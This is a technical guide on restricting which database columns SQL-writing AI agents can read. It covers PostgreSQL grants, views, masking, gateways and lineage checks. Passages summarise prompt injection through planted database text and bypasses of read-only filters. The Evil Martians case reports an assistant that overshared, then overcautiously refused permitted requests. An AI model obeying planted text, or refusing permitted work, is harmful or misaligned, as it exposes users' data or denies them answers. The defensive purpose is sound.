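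SQLCHECK succeeds because the programmer's unfinished query shows what structure to expect. An agent has no such template, since the model writes the whole query. The query for `k.*` has the structure the model intended, and no stray input has altered it. Su and Wassermann assume that the programmer's own part of a query is correct, and acknowledge that their definition doesn't cover a programmer who mistakenly writes a query to delete a needed table. If the model takes the programmer's place, asking for the keys is the same kind of mistake.

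Treating everything the model writes as untrusted input doesn't separate `k.last_used` from `k.key_value` either. *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (Ray and Ligatti, 2012) offers a definition that fits this approach better, in which an injection occurs whenever input acts as code instead of as a finished value such as a number or a piece of text. The paper shows that an attack need not change a query's structure, since an attacker can put a function call where the programmer expected a number. By this definition, every query an agent writes is an injection, because SELECT, the joins and all the column names are code.

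According to Datadog Security Labs, an ordinary application wouldn't run arbitrary SQL on a user's behalf, but agents often need more open-ended tools. The shop could regain the older protection by limiting its agent to a fixed set of prepared questions, but the agent could then answer only questions someone had anticipated.

### What syntax checks protect

Syntax checks are worth having because an agent that can alter a database can do more damage than one that can only read it. Pedro and colleagues tested five open-source applications running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old models. Attempts to get around a ban on writing succeeded in four of them. But where an application's own code refused write queries, the researchers report that neither direct attacks nor attacks through planted text changed any data. They still add query rewriting to their filter, so that a user who asks for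 their own email address doesn't receive everyone's. A SELECT-only filter would allow a query for that one address or for all of them.

A check that does less than advertised can be worse than openly having no check. Mastra, a framework for building agents, had a text-to-SQL template advertised as offering "safe SQL execution". The code converted each query to lower case and rejected it if it didn't start with `select`, with a message that only SELECT queries were allowed "for security reasons". Tal's *Improper Access Control vulnerability in Mastra AI template project template-text-to-sql* showed that this did not make the tool read-only.

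The flaw is that a SELECT can call functions that do more than read data. Some update tables. Others are for administration, and Tal used one to end another user's session, which cut off the query that user was running. A SELECT could also list the queries other people were running, which may reveal confidential data. A read-only transaction would have blocked the functions that update tables but not the one that ends a session, because that isn't among the commands PostgreSQL blocks in such a transaction. To prevent its use, the shop would have to limit what the account may do.

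Tal advised developers not to rely on the first word of a query, and to give the database account narrow, explicit permissions. He also asked Mastra to remove "secure" and "safe" from the template's description, because developers who believe a tool is read-only have little reason to add their own controls. In Node.js Security's *Bad Security Defaults in Mastra AI Frameworks Templates*, he credits Mastra with acting quickly. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes the same first-word test in a database server from ExecuteAutomation, which also accepted several statements at once.

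Even a careful check can fail if it parses SQL differently from the database. NVD's *CVE-2026-12045 Detail*, a US government record, describes a flaw in pgAdmin's assistant much like the one in Anthropic's server. Text planted in the database could lead the model to write a query that ended the read-only transaction. The developers then added a separate parser to confirm that each query was a single statement. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026), that parser and PostgreSQL ended some quoted text at different points, so the check could count one statement where PostgreSQL ran four. The final fix makes PostgreSQL itself reject text with more than one statement.

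AWS drew a similar conclusion after two flaws in its servers for agents in September 2026. In *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), which concerns an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, AWS calls a database role with minimal privileges the strongest control and the list an additional layer. *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), which concerns SQL comments that could get a statement past the check, describes the server's read-only mode as "a best-effort safeguard".

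Narrow permissions are good advice, but they also have to limit which data the agent can read. For read-only use, AWS recommends granting SELECT on the schemas (named groups of tables) the agent needs. If the shop keeps its five tables in one schema and follows that recommendation, the agent can't change any rows, but it can still read every value in `api_keys.key_value`.

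## Column permissions, views and masking inside the database

The agent needs only some of the columns in `api_keys` to answer the account manager's question. PostgreSQL lets an administrator grant SELECT on individual columns. This creates a column-level allowlist, so the account can read those columns and no others in the table. A gateway between the agent and the database can enforce a similar list, but the database's permissions apply to every query from the account, whichever program sends it.

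### A grant for three of the four columns

Suppose the agent connects as `shop_agent`. An administrator runs two commands:

```sql
REVOKE SELECT ON api_keys FROM shop_agent;

GRANT SELECT (key_id, customer_id, last_used)
ON api_keys TO shop_agent;
```

The first removes the account's permission on the whole table, if it has one. The second lets it read three columns. When the agent now sends its query for `k.*`, PostgreSQL expands the star into all four columns, finds one that the account may not read, and refuses the entire query:

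```
ERROR:  permission denied for table api_keys
```

Tacnode's *Column-Level Security*, a guide that uses PostgreSQL's syntax, shows the same behaviour with a salary column. `SELECT *` fails, and a query that names only the permitted columns succeeds.

After receiving the error, the model can correct the query:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT c.name, k.last_used
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
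JOIN api_keys k ON k.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE o.order_date BETWEEN '2026-11-23' AND '2026-11-29';
```

| name | last_used |
|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | 2026-11-28 |
| Tom Becker | 2026-09-14 |

The error names the table but not the column, so a model might wrongly conclude that all of `api_keys` is off limits. Listing only the three permitted columns in the schema description makes this mistake less likely.

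PostgreSQL resolves each name in a query to a stored column before it checks permissions, so `*`, table aliases and output labels such as `AS ref` make no difference. The permission belongs to the column, so it still applies if the column is renamed. The check also covers columns that a query uses only in a condition, a join or an aggregate, as the rule Perm(q) ⊆ Π_r requires.

### Why the table-wide grant has to go first

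According to PostgreSQL's *GRANT*, a user may read a column if they hold the permission for either that column or its whole table. Write T for "the account has SELECT on the table" and C for "the account has SELECT on this column". The account can read the column when

T ∨ C

is true. Revoking SELECT on `key_value` makes C false, but T stays true and the agent can still read the keys. An administrator who grants the whole table and then revokes one column has changed nothing. The order of the two commands also matters, because revoking SELECT on a table removes any column grants as well.

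T can be true for reasons that are easy to overlook. An account has every permission granted to it directly, to any role whose permissions it inherits, or to PUBLIC, a group that contains all roles. A table's owner has every permission on it by default, and a superuser can read everything regardless of grants. Ma and colleagues found root and superuser accounts in some servers' setup instructions, and column grants would not restrict those accounts.

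Atlas' *Read-Only Enforcement and Least-Privilege Roles for Text-to-SQL Pipelines* recommends making the agent's account a member of `pg_read_all_data`, a built-in role with SELECT on every table, and adding column grants where there is personal data. An administrator who did both would leave `key_value` readable, because the built-in role makes T true. Atlas advises revoking broad access first, but its example revokes only the direct grant on the table.

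The administrator can ask PostgreSQL for the combined result:

```sql
SELECT has_column_privilege(
  'shop_agent', 'api_keys', 'key_value', 'SELECT');
```

The answer should be false. An account may also be able to switch to another role with `SET ROLE`, which PostgreSQL allows by default for members of that role. Arcade.dev, which sells tools for agents, advises developers never to let an agent do this. It is safest for `shop_agent` to belong to no role with wider access.

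### A view without the column

The shop could instead leave `key_value` out of a view:

```sql
CREATE VIEW api_key_usage AS
SELECT key_id, customer_id, last_used
FROM api_keys;

REVOKE SELECT ON api_keys FROM shop_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON api_key_usage TO shop_agent;
```

A view handles careless queries better than a column grant does. If the agent joins `api_key_usage` instead of `api_keys`, its original query with `k.*` succeeds and returns no key.

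A view can also allow a calculation without exposing the figures behind it. The shop could give the agent a view of average salaries by department and no access to `staff`. The view would have to omit Finance, where the average is just Priya Nair's salary.

The agent can read the view `api_key_usage` without any permission on `api_keys` because PostgreSQL checks the agent's rights on the view, but the view owner's rights on `api_keys`. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* gives the example of a person who keeps a list of phone numbers, some of them private. An assistant can read a view that blanks the private numbers but can't read the list.

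The same rule makes older views dangerous. The shop's `customer_support` view returns `key_value` under the name `reference`, so any account that can read the view can read the keys, even if it has no permission on `api_keys`. An administrator might grant this access by accident, because granting SELECT on all tables in a PostgreSQL schema also grants it on the views.

Since version 15, PostgreSQL views have had a `security_invoker` option, which makes PostgreSQL check access to the underlying tables using the permissions of the user running the query. With this option, querying `customer_support` would fail for an agent that lacks permission on `key_value`. But an agent querying `api_key_usage` would then need the three column grants too.

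Chavez (2026), in *Add SECURITY_INVOKER_VIEWS option to CREATE DATABASE*, proposed a database-wide setting because developers easily miss the `security_invoker` option when they create a view. Another developer, Laurenz Albe, replied that the change could cause unexpected "permission denied" errors in existing scripts. For now, developers have to set the option on each view.

Views hide columns more reliably than they hide rows. If a view filters out rows, PostgreSQL may run a function from the user's query before it applies the filter, so the function receives the hidden rows. Setting the `security_barrier` option prevents this but sometimes makes queries much slower. The `api_key_usage` view doesn't need the option because it removes a column and keeps every row.

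### SQLite's authorizer

SQLite runs inside an application and has no user accounts to grant permissions to, but the application can supply a function that approves or refuses each action a query attempts. SQLite's *Compile-Time Authorization Callbacks* recommends using one for SQL from untrusted sources.

SQLite calls the function while it compiles the query, before any data comes out. For each column that the query would read, it passes the table and column names, and the function returns one of three answers:

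- `SQLITE_OK` allows the read.
- `SQLITE_DENY` rejects the whole query with an error.
- `SQLITE_IGNORE` lets the query run with NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, in place of the column.

In *SQLite Database Authorization and Access Control with Python*, Leifer uses `SQLITE_IGNORE` to hide a password column. This suits an agent that writes `k.*`, because the query still returns the other columns. But the SQLite source code shows that NULL replaces the column wherever the query uses it, including in conditions. If someone asked which customers have no stored key, the query would raise no error and the agent would wrongly list every customer. `SQLITE_DENY` is safer for questions about the hidden column itself.

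SQLite also calls the function for columns that a query reaches through a view. Unlike PostgreSQL's column grant, an authorizer that denies access to `api_keys.key_value` would therefore also block `customer_support`.

The function can easily be too strict. The sample in Atlas's guide approves only the action of running a SELECT. Reading a column is a separate action, so the sample would reject every ordinary query on a table.

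The authorizer is off by default and covers only the connection where the application installs it. If the agent can also run Python, it could open the database file through a new connection that has no authorizer. The operating system's file permissions have to prevent that.

### Masking and projection policies

Dynamic masking leaves the stored data unchanged and replaces values as the database answers a query. In Microsoft's SQL Server, an administrator would protect the keys like this:

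```sql
ALTER TABLE api_keys
ALTER COLUMN key_value
ADD MASKED WITH (FUNCTION = 'default()');
```

The query for `k.*` now runs and returns `XXXX` in place of each key. Administrators and accounts with the UNMASK permission still see the real values. Microsoft's *Masking Sensitive Data in Azure SQL* (2026) calls masking especially valuable for databases that companies expose to AI agents through MCP servers, and lists as one advantage that applications cannot bypass it.

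Microsoft's product manual, *Dynamic data masking*, is more cautious, saying that the feature limits exposure in a set of predefined queries. It doesn't stop people who can write their own queries from working out the hidden values, because query conditions still compare the real values. Agents write their own queries, so masking doesn't stop them from doing this either. *Dynamic Data Masking*, a post on Microsoft's Azure SQL blog (MadhumitaTripathyMSFT, 2026), likewise describes masking as a way to standardise how values appear, not as protection for the underlying data.

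A masked value can also look like a real answer. Microsoft replaces masked numbers with zero and masks any output computed from them. An agent that asked for the average salary would receive 0 and might report it as the actual average.

Snowflake, a cloud data platform, applies its masks more widely. Its *Understanding Column-level Security* explains that the system rewrites a query so that the mask replaces the column everywhere, including in conditions, joins and groupings. This makes it much harder to test guesses about the real values, but it can produce wrong results. Suppose the shop had a newsletter table with the same two email addresses as `customers`, and masked both columns with six asterisks. A join on email would match each customer with both newsletter rows and return four pairs instead of two.

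Snowflake's projection policies take the opposite approach by letting queries use a column without outputting it. "Projection" is the database term for choosing the columns that a query outputs. With a policy on `customers.email`, queries can still filter and join on the addresses, so the shop and a business partner could find the customers they have in common without either listing its addresses. Depending on the setting, a query that tries to output the column fails or returns NULL in its place. Snowflake's *Projection policies* adds that the system traces a column through views to its original table, so renaming the column in a view doesn't remove the restriction.

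Snowflake acknowledges that its projection policies don't prevent every leak. If an unprotected table holds the same email address as the protected one, a user can join the two tables and read the address from the unprotected table. In rare cases, an error message can contain a value from the protected column. Snowflake recommends projection policies for use with partners a company already trusts. Where the company must prevent leaks, Snowflake advises leaving the column out of the data or using differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to results.

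The table compares what happens when a query uses a protected column in each of four ways. The results apply when the user running the query has no exemption and no other access to the data.

| Control | Output | Filtering | Joining | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL column grant | Blocked with an error | Blocked with an error | Blocked with an error | Blocked with an error |
| View without the column | Blocked: no such column | Blocked: no such column | Blocked: no such column | Blocked: no such column |
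| SQLite authorizer, DENY | Blocked with an error | Blocked with an error | Blocked with an error | Blocked with an error |
| SQLite authorizer, IGNORE | Returns NULL | Compares NULL | Compares NULL | Computes from NULL |
| SQL Server masking | Returns the mask | Allowed on real values | Allowed on real values in the same database | Returns a masked result |
| Snowflake masking | Returns the mask | Compares the mask | Compares the mask | Computes from the mask |
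| Snowflake projection policy | Error or NULL | Allowed on real values | Allowed on real values | Error or NULL |

The last cell is based on Snowflake's statement that columns derived from a protected column are also NULL, which should include an average. For credential columns, the shop should choose a control that blocks all four uses, because almost no question requires even a comparison with a real key.

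### What happens when someone adds a column

Suppose a developer adds a column called `webhook_secret` to `api_keys` without telling anyone. `shop_agent` can't read it, because the column grant covers only three named columns. If the shop had instead masked `key_value` and left the rest of the table open, the next query for `k.*` would return the new secret in full.

Let K be the table's columns, A the columns on an allowlist and D those on a denylist, which names the columns to refuse. The account can read

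K ∩ A under the allowlist, and K \ D under the denylist.

A new column starts on neither list, so the allowlist blocks it and the denylist allows it. If the allowlist blocks a harmless column, somebody will ask about it, get an error and request access. A sensitive column missing from the denylist causes no error, so the shop may not notice for months.

A view with named columns is also an allowlist. PostgreSQL expands the star when it creates a view, so even a view defined with `SELECT *` doesn't pick up columns added to the table later. Masks and projection policies are denylists, because a column stays open until an administrator protects it. A SQLite authorizer can work either way, depending on what it returns for unlisted columns.

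Tags make a long denylist easier to maintain. Snowflake's *Tag-based projection policies* describes how an administrator can attach a policy to a tag such as "credential", so that it applies to every column with that tag. This feature entered public preview on 21 July 2026, according to Classmethod. Google Cloud's *Introduction to column-level access control* describes a similar system in BigQuery, where only members of a chosen group can read columns with a given tag, and the administrator can add masking. But neither system protects `webhook_secret` until somebody tags it.

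### Passing the user's identity to the database

With a single service account, the shop has to choose one allowlist for everyone, from the finance director to the intern.

One solution is to keep a separate database account for each kind of user. Arcade.dev considers a shared account acceptable when everyone using the agent should have the same access, such as the members of one department. Otherwise it suggests a connection for each type of user. Separate accounts work with ordinary PostgreSQL grants, but the number of accounts grows with the number of roles.

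Another is to send the user's identity along with the query. Sacheth (2026), in *Oracle Deep Data Security Guide*, describes how a recent Oracle product does this:

1. The user signs in through the company's identity system, the service that also controls their other logins.
2. The agent's program obtains signed tokens that identify the user and the program.
3. The program's database driver sends them with each SQL request.
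4. The database verifies the tokens, finds the roles of the user and the program, and applies the corresponding permissions.

The user doesn't need a database account. A permission for the shop's support staff could read:

```sql
CREATE DATA GRANT key_usage AS
SELECT (key_id, customer_id, last_used)
ON api_keys
TO support_staff;
```

A grant can also include a condition on the user, so that each employee can read only their own salary. DBTA's *Oracle Showcases its Deep Data Security Solution* reports that Deep Data Security denies access unless a policy explicitly grants it. As in PostgreSQL, grants are cumulative, so one broad grant can expose data that several narrower ones leave out.

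Identity alone doesn't help with the support engineer who may read `key_value` but whose agent only needs `last_used`. For that, the database has to limit the agent separately. Write Π_user for the user's permissions and Π_agent for the most that the agent may ever do. The rule from earlier becomes

Perm(q) ⊆ Π_user ∩ Π_agent.

The shop would leave `key_value` out of Π_agent. The engineer could then read a key directly, but the agent couldn't read it for anyone. Oracle's product similarly restricts a program to the data its own roles permit, even when the user has broader access. Snowflake's *Agent identity* describes a privilege ceiling for agents that can only narrow the user's rights.

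Snowflake can also mask a column only when an agent runs the query. In an example from Snowflake's *IS_AGENT_ACTIVATED (SYS_CONTEXT function)*, a person sees full social security numbers, but their agent receives only the last four digits. This works only if Snowflake recognises the agent. It marks its own agents automatically, but an outside agent that connects with just a user's access token looks like the user and receives the full numbers. A policy that masks the column for everyone except known human sessions would be safer, because any session Snowflake couldn't identify would receive masked data.

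The program that runs the agent must set the identity, because text in a prompt can influence anything the model sets. Some systems store the user's region or customer number in a session setting that the access rules check. If the agent's SQL can change that setting, the agent can change whose data it can read. Snowflake's *Multi-tenancy for Cortex Agents* therefore recommends making such attributes immutable.

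### Where column permissions fall short

Secrets often sit in columns that aren't labeled as credentials. If a customer writes to support that "EXAMPLE-KEY-7F3A has stopped working", the key ends up in a column of messages. JSON columns, which hold many named fields in one value, can mix a language preference with an access token. A column grant covers the whole value or none of it. Masking has also had limits, and Microsoft acknowledged in an older post that it couldn't pick out card or social security numbers within a block of text. For JSON, the usual remedy is to move the token to its own column or give the agent a view that extracts only the harmless fields. Free text has no named fields to separate, so a company has to search the contents or withhold the column.

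Functions can bypass column permissions in the same way as views. PostgreSQL runs a function with the caller's rights by default, but a developer can mark it `SECURITY DEFINER` so that it runs with the owner's rights. If such a function returns a customer's full profile, including the API key, the agent may be able to call it, because PostgreSQL lets every role execute new functions unless an administrator revokes that permission. Snowflake warns that a policy that checks the current role inside a procedure with owner's rights uses the owner's context, not the caller's. The standard response is to review every view and function that runs with its owner's rights, revoke general access to them, and grant the agent access only to those it needs.

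Copies of the data may not keep the original's restrictions. Many companies copy their databases every night into a warehouse, a separate database for analysis. The copy doesn't include PostgreSQL's grants, so an agent connected to the warehouse might read `key_value` freely. Within Snowflake, a role that sees unmasked values can insert them into an unprotected column, where others can read them. The shop can keep credentials out of the warehouse by running the nightly copy under an account that can't read credential columns. Backups have to include those columns, because the shop couldn't restore the service without the keys and password hashes. The shop therefore has to encrypt its backups and keep agents away from them. Storing only digests of the keys limits the damage if those protections fail.

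An allowlist can also become wrong without any change to the table's structure. Suppose an administrator lets the agent read a column of delivery notes when it contains nothing sensitive, and customers later start writing door codes there. The agent can still read the column. Companies respond by reviewing permissions periodically and scanning the data automatically. A review also needs an owner for each column who knows what people now store in it, which is probably the hardest part to keep up.

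Strict permissions block some legitimate queries. A security engineer might ask whether any two customers share an API key. The query would return only a count, but the database would reject it because comparing the keys requires permission to read `key_value`. An administrator can create a view that returns just the count, or let the engineer run the check under a different account. Sacheth objects that with column permissions, the same query can work for some users and fail for others, which can make applications unstable. This matters less for an agent, which can read the error and write a narrower query, than for a program with fixed SQL. Pythian's *Column Level Security BigQuery(GCP)* describes a monitor-only mode, recommended by Google, that shows administrators which existing users the new restrictions would block before they are enforced.

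## Checking which columns a query uses before it runs

Column grants apply to database accounts, so they don't work in SQLite, which has no accounts, and they can't give different permissions to people who share a service account. In either case, a company can put a gateway between the agent and the database. The gateway is a program that identifies which stored columns each query would read, then forwards or blocks the query. The agent must have no other connection to the database, because the gateway checks only the queries that pass through it.

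### From a query's text to its columns

A gateway can decide by column in seven steps:

1. Parse the text into a tree, using the grammar of the database that will run it, and refuse anything except a single SELECT.
2. Resolve the names. Match each alias to its table and each column to the table it comes from, working outward from the innermost subquery.
3. Expand each star into a list of columns from the catalogue.
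4. Replace each view with its stored definition, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until only columns of real tables remain.
5. Record every column together with its use, such as output, join, condition, grouping or aggregate.
6. Compare the set with the permissions Π_r of the reader's role, or with Π_user ∩ Π_agent if the agent has limits of its own.
7. Allow the query, refuse it or rewrite it.

Step 2 needs the catalogue for any column written without a table name, such as `last_used` in this query:

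```sql
SELECT name, last_used
FROM customers JOIN api_keys USING (customer_id);
```

`USING` is short for a join condition, so the query reads `customer_id` from both tables although the text mentions it once.

SQLGlot, an open-source SQL parser written in Python, can do the first four steps if a developer supplies the table schemas and view definitions. Fei and colleagues used it to extract the permissions that each query in their tests required. In SQLGlot's own benchmarks, parsing takes about 0.2 milliseconds for a short query and 2.6 milliseconds for a longer analytical one. SQLGlot doesn't resolve names by default because doing so adds overhead and complexity, so a developer who only lists the column references in the parsed tree would find a star in the account manager's query and no mention of `key_value`.

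Tools that lack the catalogue misread the star (`*`) in a query. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which a view selects `w.*` from another view. SQLLineage, an existing tool, recorded the star as a column and left out the four columns it stood for.

Now suppose the shop's agent may read all of `customers` and `orders`, and every column of `api_keys` except `key_value`. For the query with `k.*`, the gateway extracts eight columns:

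| Stored column | Use | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| `customers.name` | Output | Yes |
| `customers.customer_id` | Join | Yes |
| `orders.customer_id` | Join | Yes |
| `orders.order_date` | Condition | Yes |
| `api_keys.key_id` | Output | Yes |
| `api_keys.customer_id` | Output and join | Yes |
| `api_keys.key_value` | Output | No |
| `api_keys.last_used` | Output | Yes |

The difference between what the query needs and what the agent may read is one triple:

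Perm(q) \ Π_agent = {(`api_keys`, `key_value`, SELECT)}.

The gateway therefore stops the query. It would also stop `SELECT name, reference FROM customer_support`, because step 4 traces `reference` to the same column. Since step 5 records how the query uses each column, the gateway could also apply finer rules. For example, the column-use policies of Miyamoto and colleagues can permit an average salary but not a list of salaries.

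### Refusing or rewriting

If the gateway refuses a query, it can report to the agent which column caused the problem, whereas PostgreSQL's error names only the table. The guide *Field-Level Permission Checks for Text-to-SQL Systems* recommends returning the column, how the query used it and which rule that broke, so that the application can repair the query. But Fei and colleagues point out that this kind of check doesn't show whether a permitted query could have answered the question. A refusal protects the data but may leave the account manager without an answer.

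The gateway could instead replace `k.*` with the three permitted columns and run the query. The database engine Firebolt itself expands `SELECT *` to the columns a user may read and rejects a query that names any other column.

A gateway can reasonably rewrite `SELECT *` to leave out sensitive columns, but rewriting other queries is risky. If a query looks up a customer by API key and the gateway deletes that condition, the query returns every customer. Removing an output column from a `DISTINCT` query can also change the answer, because rows that differed only in that column become one. A gateway should probably rewrite only `SELECT *`, tell the agent which columns it removed, and refuse any other query that uses a sensitive column.

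### Why lineage alone isn't an access check

Column lineage tools do much of the same analysis, so they are a natural starting point for a gateway. Zhang and colleagues count a stored column as part of an output column's lineage if changing the stored column could change the output. They separate columns that contribute values directly from columns that the query only refers to, for instance in a join or condition.

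Some tools record only direct contributions. DataHub's *SQL Lineage* explains that its parser leaves out columns used only to filter rows, because their values don't appear in the output. That makes sense for someone who wants to know where a report's figures come from, but it would be a mistake in a gateway. For example:

```sql
SELECT name FROM staff WHERE salary > 60000;
```

DataHub's lineage for this query would include `staff.name` but not `staff.salary`, even though the result reveals that Omar Haddad and Priya Nair each earn more than 60,000. The gateway therefore has to collect the columns a query filters on as well as the columns it returns.

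### The Evil Martians case

*Access control for AI agents on Rails*, published in August 2026 by the software consultancy Evil Martians, describes how the company found and closed a leak in its own assistant. The company handles staffing, reviews and payments in Solaris, an internal application that uses SQLite. Employees ask questions about the data through an assistant called Ocean. Ocean's database tool accepted any single SELECT, blocked writes and returned at most 500 rows. The developers thought these limits were enough because everyone in the company could already see much of the data.

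Then peer reviews moved into Solaris, and the CEO asked whether Ocean exposed them. Nobody was sure, so the team tested it on demonstration data. Without using prompt injection or any other trick, they asked for all active review assignments, including the names of the people under review, the written feedback and the scores. Ocean returned all of this and added a column of reviewers' names, which they hadn't requested.

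Solaris already had rules about who could see which reviews. These rules were in Ruby code that ran when an employee opened a page, and Ocean's SQL went to the database without passing through that code. The team considered several ways to close the gap:

- Removing SQL access would have been simple, but Ocean could then answer only questions for which someone had built a tool.
- Database views or roles would have duplicated rules that already existed in Ruby.
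- A program that inserted the rules into arbitrary SQL would have made privacy depend on a query rewriter the team had written itself.
- A prototype generated lookup tools from the rules and read SQLite's compiled queries to find out which tables they touched. It worked, but it was harder to audit than the rules it was meant to protect, and the team deleted most of it.

In the final design, each table's policy in the application also declares which rows and columns Ocean may read, and includes some notes to help the model. For peer reviews, an employee can reach only the assignments in which they are the reviewer, and only columns such as the due date and submission date. Ocean can't query a table without such a declaration.

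Ocean can now write free-form SQL only over tables whose rows and columns are all open to the user. Before a query runs, a parser lists its tables, and the SQL tool rejects the query if any of them is restricted. To read a restricted table, Ocean has to use a narrower tool that applies the application's rules. This tool takes a table, exact-match filters, a list of columns, a simple ordering and a limit.

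This gateway controls access by table, so it doesn't need to expand `SELECT *` or resolve column names. At the shop, the same design would exclude `api_keys` from free SQL. The agent would fetch customer numbers and dates of last use through the narrow tool, then use those customer numbers in a query on `customers` and `orders`. The weakness is that the agent could immediately read a new column in a fully open table, though not a new table.

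The change made Ocean slower and less flexible. One question about an employee's pending reviews and shared projects took at least six tool calls, where a single join might have been enough before. The narrow tool can't join or aggregate. The parser uses PostgreSQL's grammar while Solaris runs on SQLite, so Ocean can only use SQL that both accept.

Ocean also became too cautious. It sometimes treated words such as "all" and "everyone" as attempts to bypass the rules, and refused a request to show all current reviews. The developers changed the prompt to explain that "all" means all the rows the user may see. Ocean then returned the permitted information, under the same access rules as before.

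When the team repeated the original test, Ocean returned two assignments but no feedback or scores. The developers also wrote 14 tests that run the real model. Some of these plant a secret value in the database and fail if it appears in an answer, which is checked by ordinary code rather than a language model.

The case is one company's account of its own system, and the published tests use demonstration data. Its explanation of the cause is still convincing, because Ocean's SQL bypassed the only code containing the rules for who could read a review. SQLite's authorizer could have blocked the feedback and score columns in every query, but it couldn't have limited employees to their own assignments.

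### When an agent reuses a stored result

Suppose the shop's finance director asks the agent for the average salary in Sales. The agent computes 61,000 and stores the result for reuse. An account manager who isn't allowed to read `staff.salary` then asks the same question, and the agent answers with the stored result. The gateway checked the original query against the director's permissions, but it doesn't check the account manager's because the agent answers without running a query.

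Sangaraju and Vissa (2026), in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, propose storing each result with its column lineage. Let C₁ to C_k be the sets of columns read in the k steps of a computation, and let R be the company's list of sensitive columns. The sensitive columns behind a stored result a are

S(a) = (C₁ ∪ … ∪ C_k) ∩ R.

If P(d) is the set of columns that department d may read, the memory returns the result only when

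S(a) ⊆ P(d).

For the stored average, S(a) contains `staff.salary`, so the account manager doesn't receive the average. If no stored result passes the check, the agent has to compute a new one within the requester's own permissions.

Sangaraju and Vissa prove that if the recorded lineage is complete, this gate never returns a result derived from a sensitive column outside P(d). This holds because the program can return only a stored result that has passed the gate or a new one that the requester was entitled to compute. The hard part is keeping the lineage complete. If nobody recorded that a risk score was computed from income, the gate lets the score through.

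They also simulated departments that share a memory. Without the gate, 18.8% of requests leaked a restricted result in a five-table database and 25.5% in an eight-table one. With the gate and complete lineage, none did, as the proof guarantees. The share of requests answered from memory fell from 95.8% to about 82%, so the agents had to run more queries.

The simulation is more informative about incomplete lineage. When the system recorded only half of each step's columns, 16.3% of requests leaked in the smaller database, nearly as many as without a gate. Measured leaks reached zero once the system recorded 75% of each step's columns in the smaller database and 90% in the larger one. These rates depend on the simulated workload, but they suggest that a partial record can give very little protection.

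Another test used an actual agent with Northwind, a sample database. SQLGlot extracted the lineage from each query, so the agent didn't have to report it. The system leaked nothing over nine requests from different departments. It answered four from memory and ran five new queries, two of them after the gate had blocked a stored result.

Nine requests are too few to establish much. Even if they had been a random sample, zero leaks in nine would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 28%. A system that leaked 18.8% of the time, like the simulated memory with no gate, would have no leaks in nine requests about 15% of the time. The gate also had something to block in only two of the nine. Sangaraju and Vissa call the test a feasibility demonstration, not evidence that the system is ready for production.

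### Where the analysis breaks

The rule Perm(q) ⊆ Π_r approves any query in which the gateway finds no columns, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Several common failures cause the gateway to find none.

When SQLGlot can't parse a statement, it may store the text unchanged as an opaque command instead of raising an error, so a program that searches the command for columns finds none. dltHub, which makes a Python library for loading data, documents an option that skips a star (`*`) when the schema doesn't contain its table. Both behaviours suit the tools' usual purposes, but a gateway that relied on them could approve a query without identifying all the columns it uses.

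The gateway has to refuse any query containing a statement, table, column or function it doesn't recognise. It can't refuse every query with an empty column set, because `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders` names no column and is usually harmless.

Sangaraju and Vissa acknowledge that their system has trouble with views, stored procedures and deeply nested aliases. They argue that the only harm is that it blocks too much, because it treats a result as fully sensitive when extraction fails. But when the parser can't resolve a view, it records the view's name and reports no failure, so the safeguard never takes effect. They concede that such a view "quietly violates" the assumption of complete lineage.

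Each database has its own dialect of SQL. An, Mahathevan and Rigger (2026), in *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation*, give the example of `OPTION`, which can be an ordinary name in PostgreSQL but starts a separate clause in SQL Server. They cite a finding that about 70% of the queries in PostgreSQL's test suite don't work on other systems. Test suites use many unusual features, so an agent's queries should cause fewer problems.

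If the gateway refuses queries it can't parse, they are only an inconvenience. The greater danger is a query that the gateway and the database both accept but interpret differently, as happened with the quoted text in pgAdmin's assistant. Capitalization can cause the same mismatch. Snowflake converts unquoted names to upper case and PostgreSQL converts them to lower case, so a gateway set to the wrong dialect might check one column while the database reads another.

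An and colleagues built a parser that uses a language model to split up any query its grammar can't handle. On the hardest of eight dialects, it parsed about 2.4 times as many queries as SQLGlot. They describe it as a best-effort tool and leave correctness-critical uses to future work, which should rule it out for access decisions. The database's own parser is safer where one is available. Zhang and colleagues' tool can also get PostgreSQL's plan for a query, in which the database has already resolved the names.

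**Procedures and dynamic SQL.** A query might call a function stored in the database, such as `customer_profile(101)`, which may read `key_value` even though the query's text doesn't mention that column. The gateway could look up the function's definition, but this doesn't work if the function uses dynamic SQL, meaning that it assembles a query from pieces of text while it runs, because that query doesn't exist yet when the gateway makes its decision. The practical solution is to keep a list of approved functions and the columns each one reads.

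**Outdated catalogues.** Suppose the gateway copies the catalogue every night, and a developer adds `webhook_secret` to `api_keys` the next day. Before the next copy, a user who may read the other four columns sends a query that selects `k.*`. The gateway expands the star into those four columns and approves the query, but the database returns all five. The gateway can prevent this by sending its expanded query instead of the original. This doesn't help if someone has changed a view's definition since the last copy, so the gateway also needs to refresh its catalogue whenever the database structure changes.

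### Gateway or engine

A database engine can make the same decision with fewer of these problems. Hydrolix's *Column-level Access Control* describes a data platform whose query system parses each query and rejects it if it includes a column the account may not read. The same program checks the column names and runs the query, so each name refers to the same column in both steps.

The table compares a gateway with PostgreSQL's column grants.

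| Situation | Gateway | Column grant |
|---|---|---|
| `k.*` includes `key_value` | Refuses or rewrites | Refuses |
| A view returns `key_value` under another name | Refuses if its copy of the definition is current | Allows if the view's owner may read the column |
| Someone has just added a column | May miss it | Refuses |
| A function builds its own SQL | Finds no columns | Checks when the function runs, unless it uses its owner's rights |
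| Users share a service account | Can apply each user's rules | Applies the same rules to everyone |
| A query arrives by another route | Doesn't check it | Checks it |

The database engine is the better place to enforce a rule that is the same for every user, such as keeping API keys and password hashes from the agent, because a column grant still works if the gateway has a fault.

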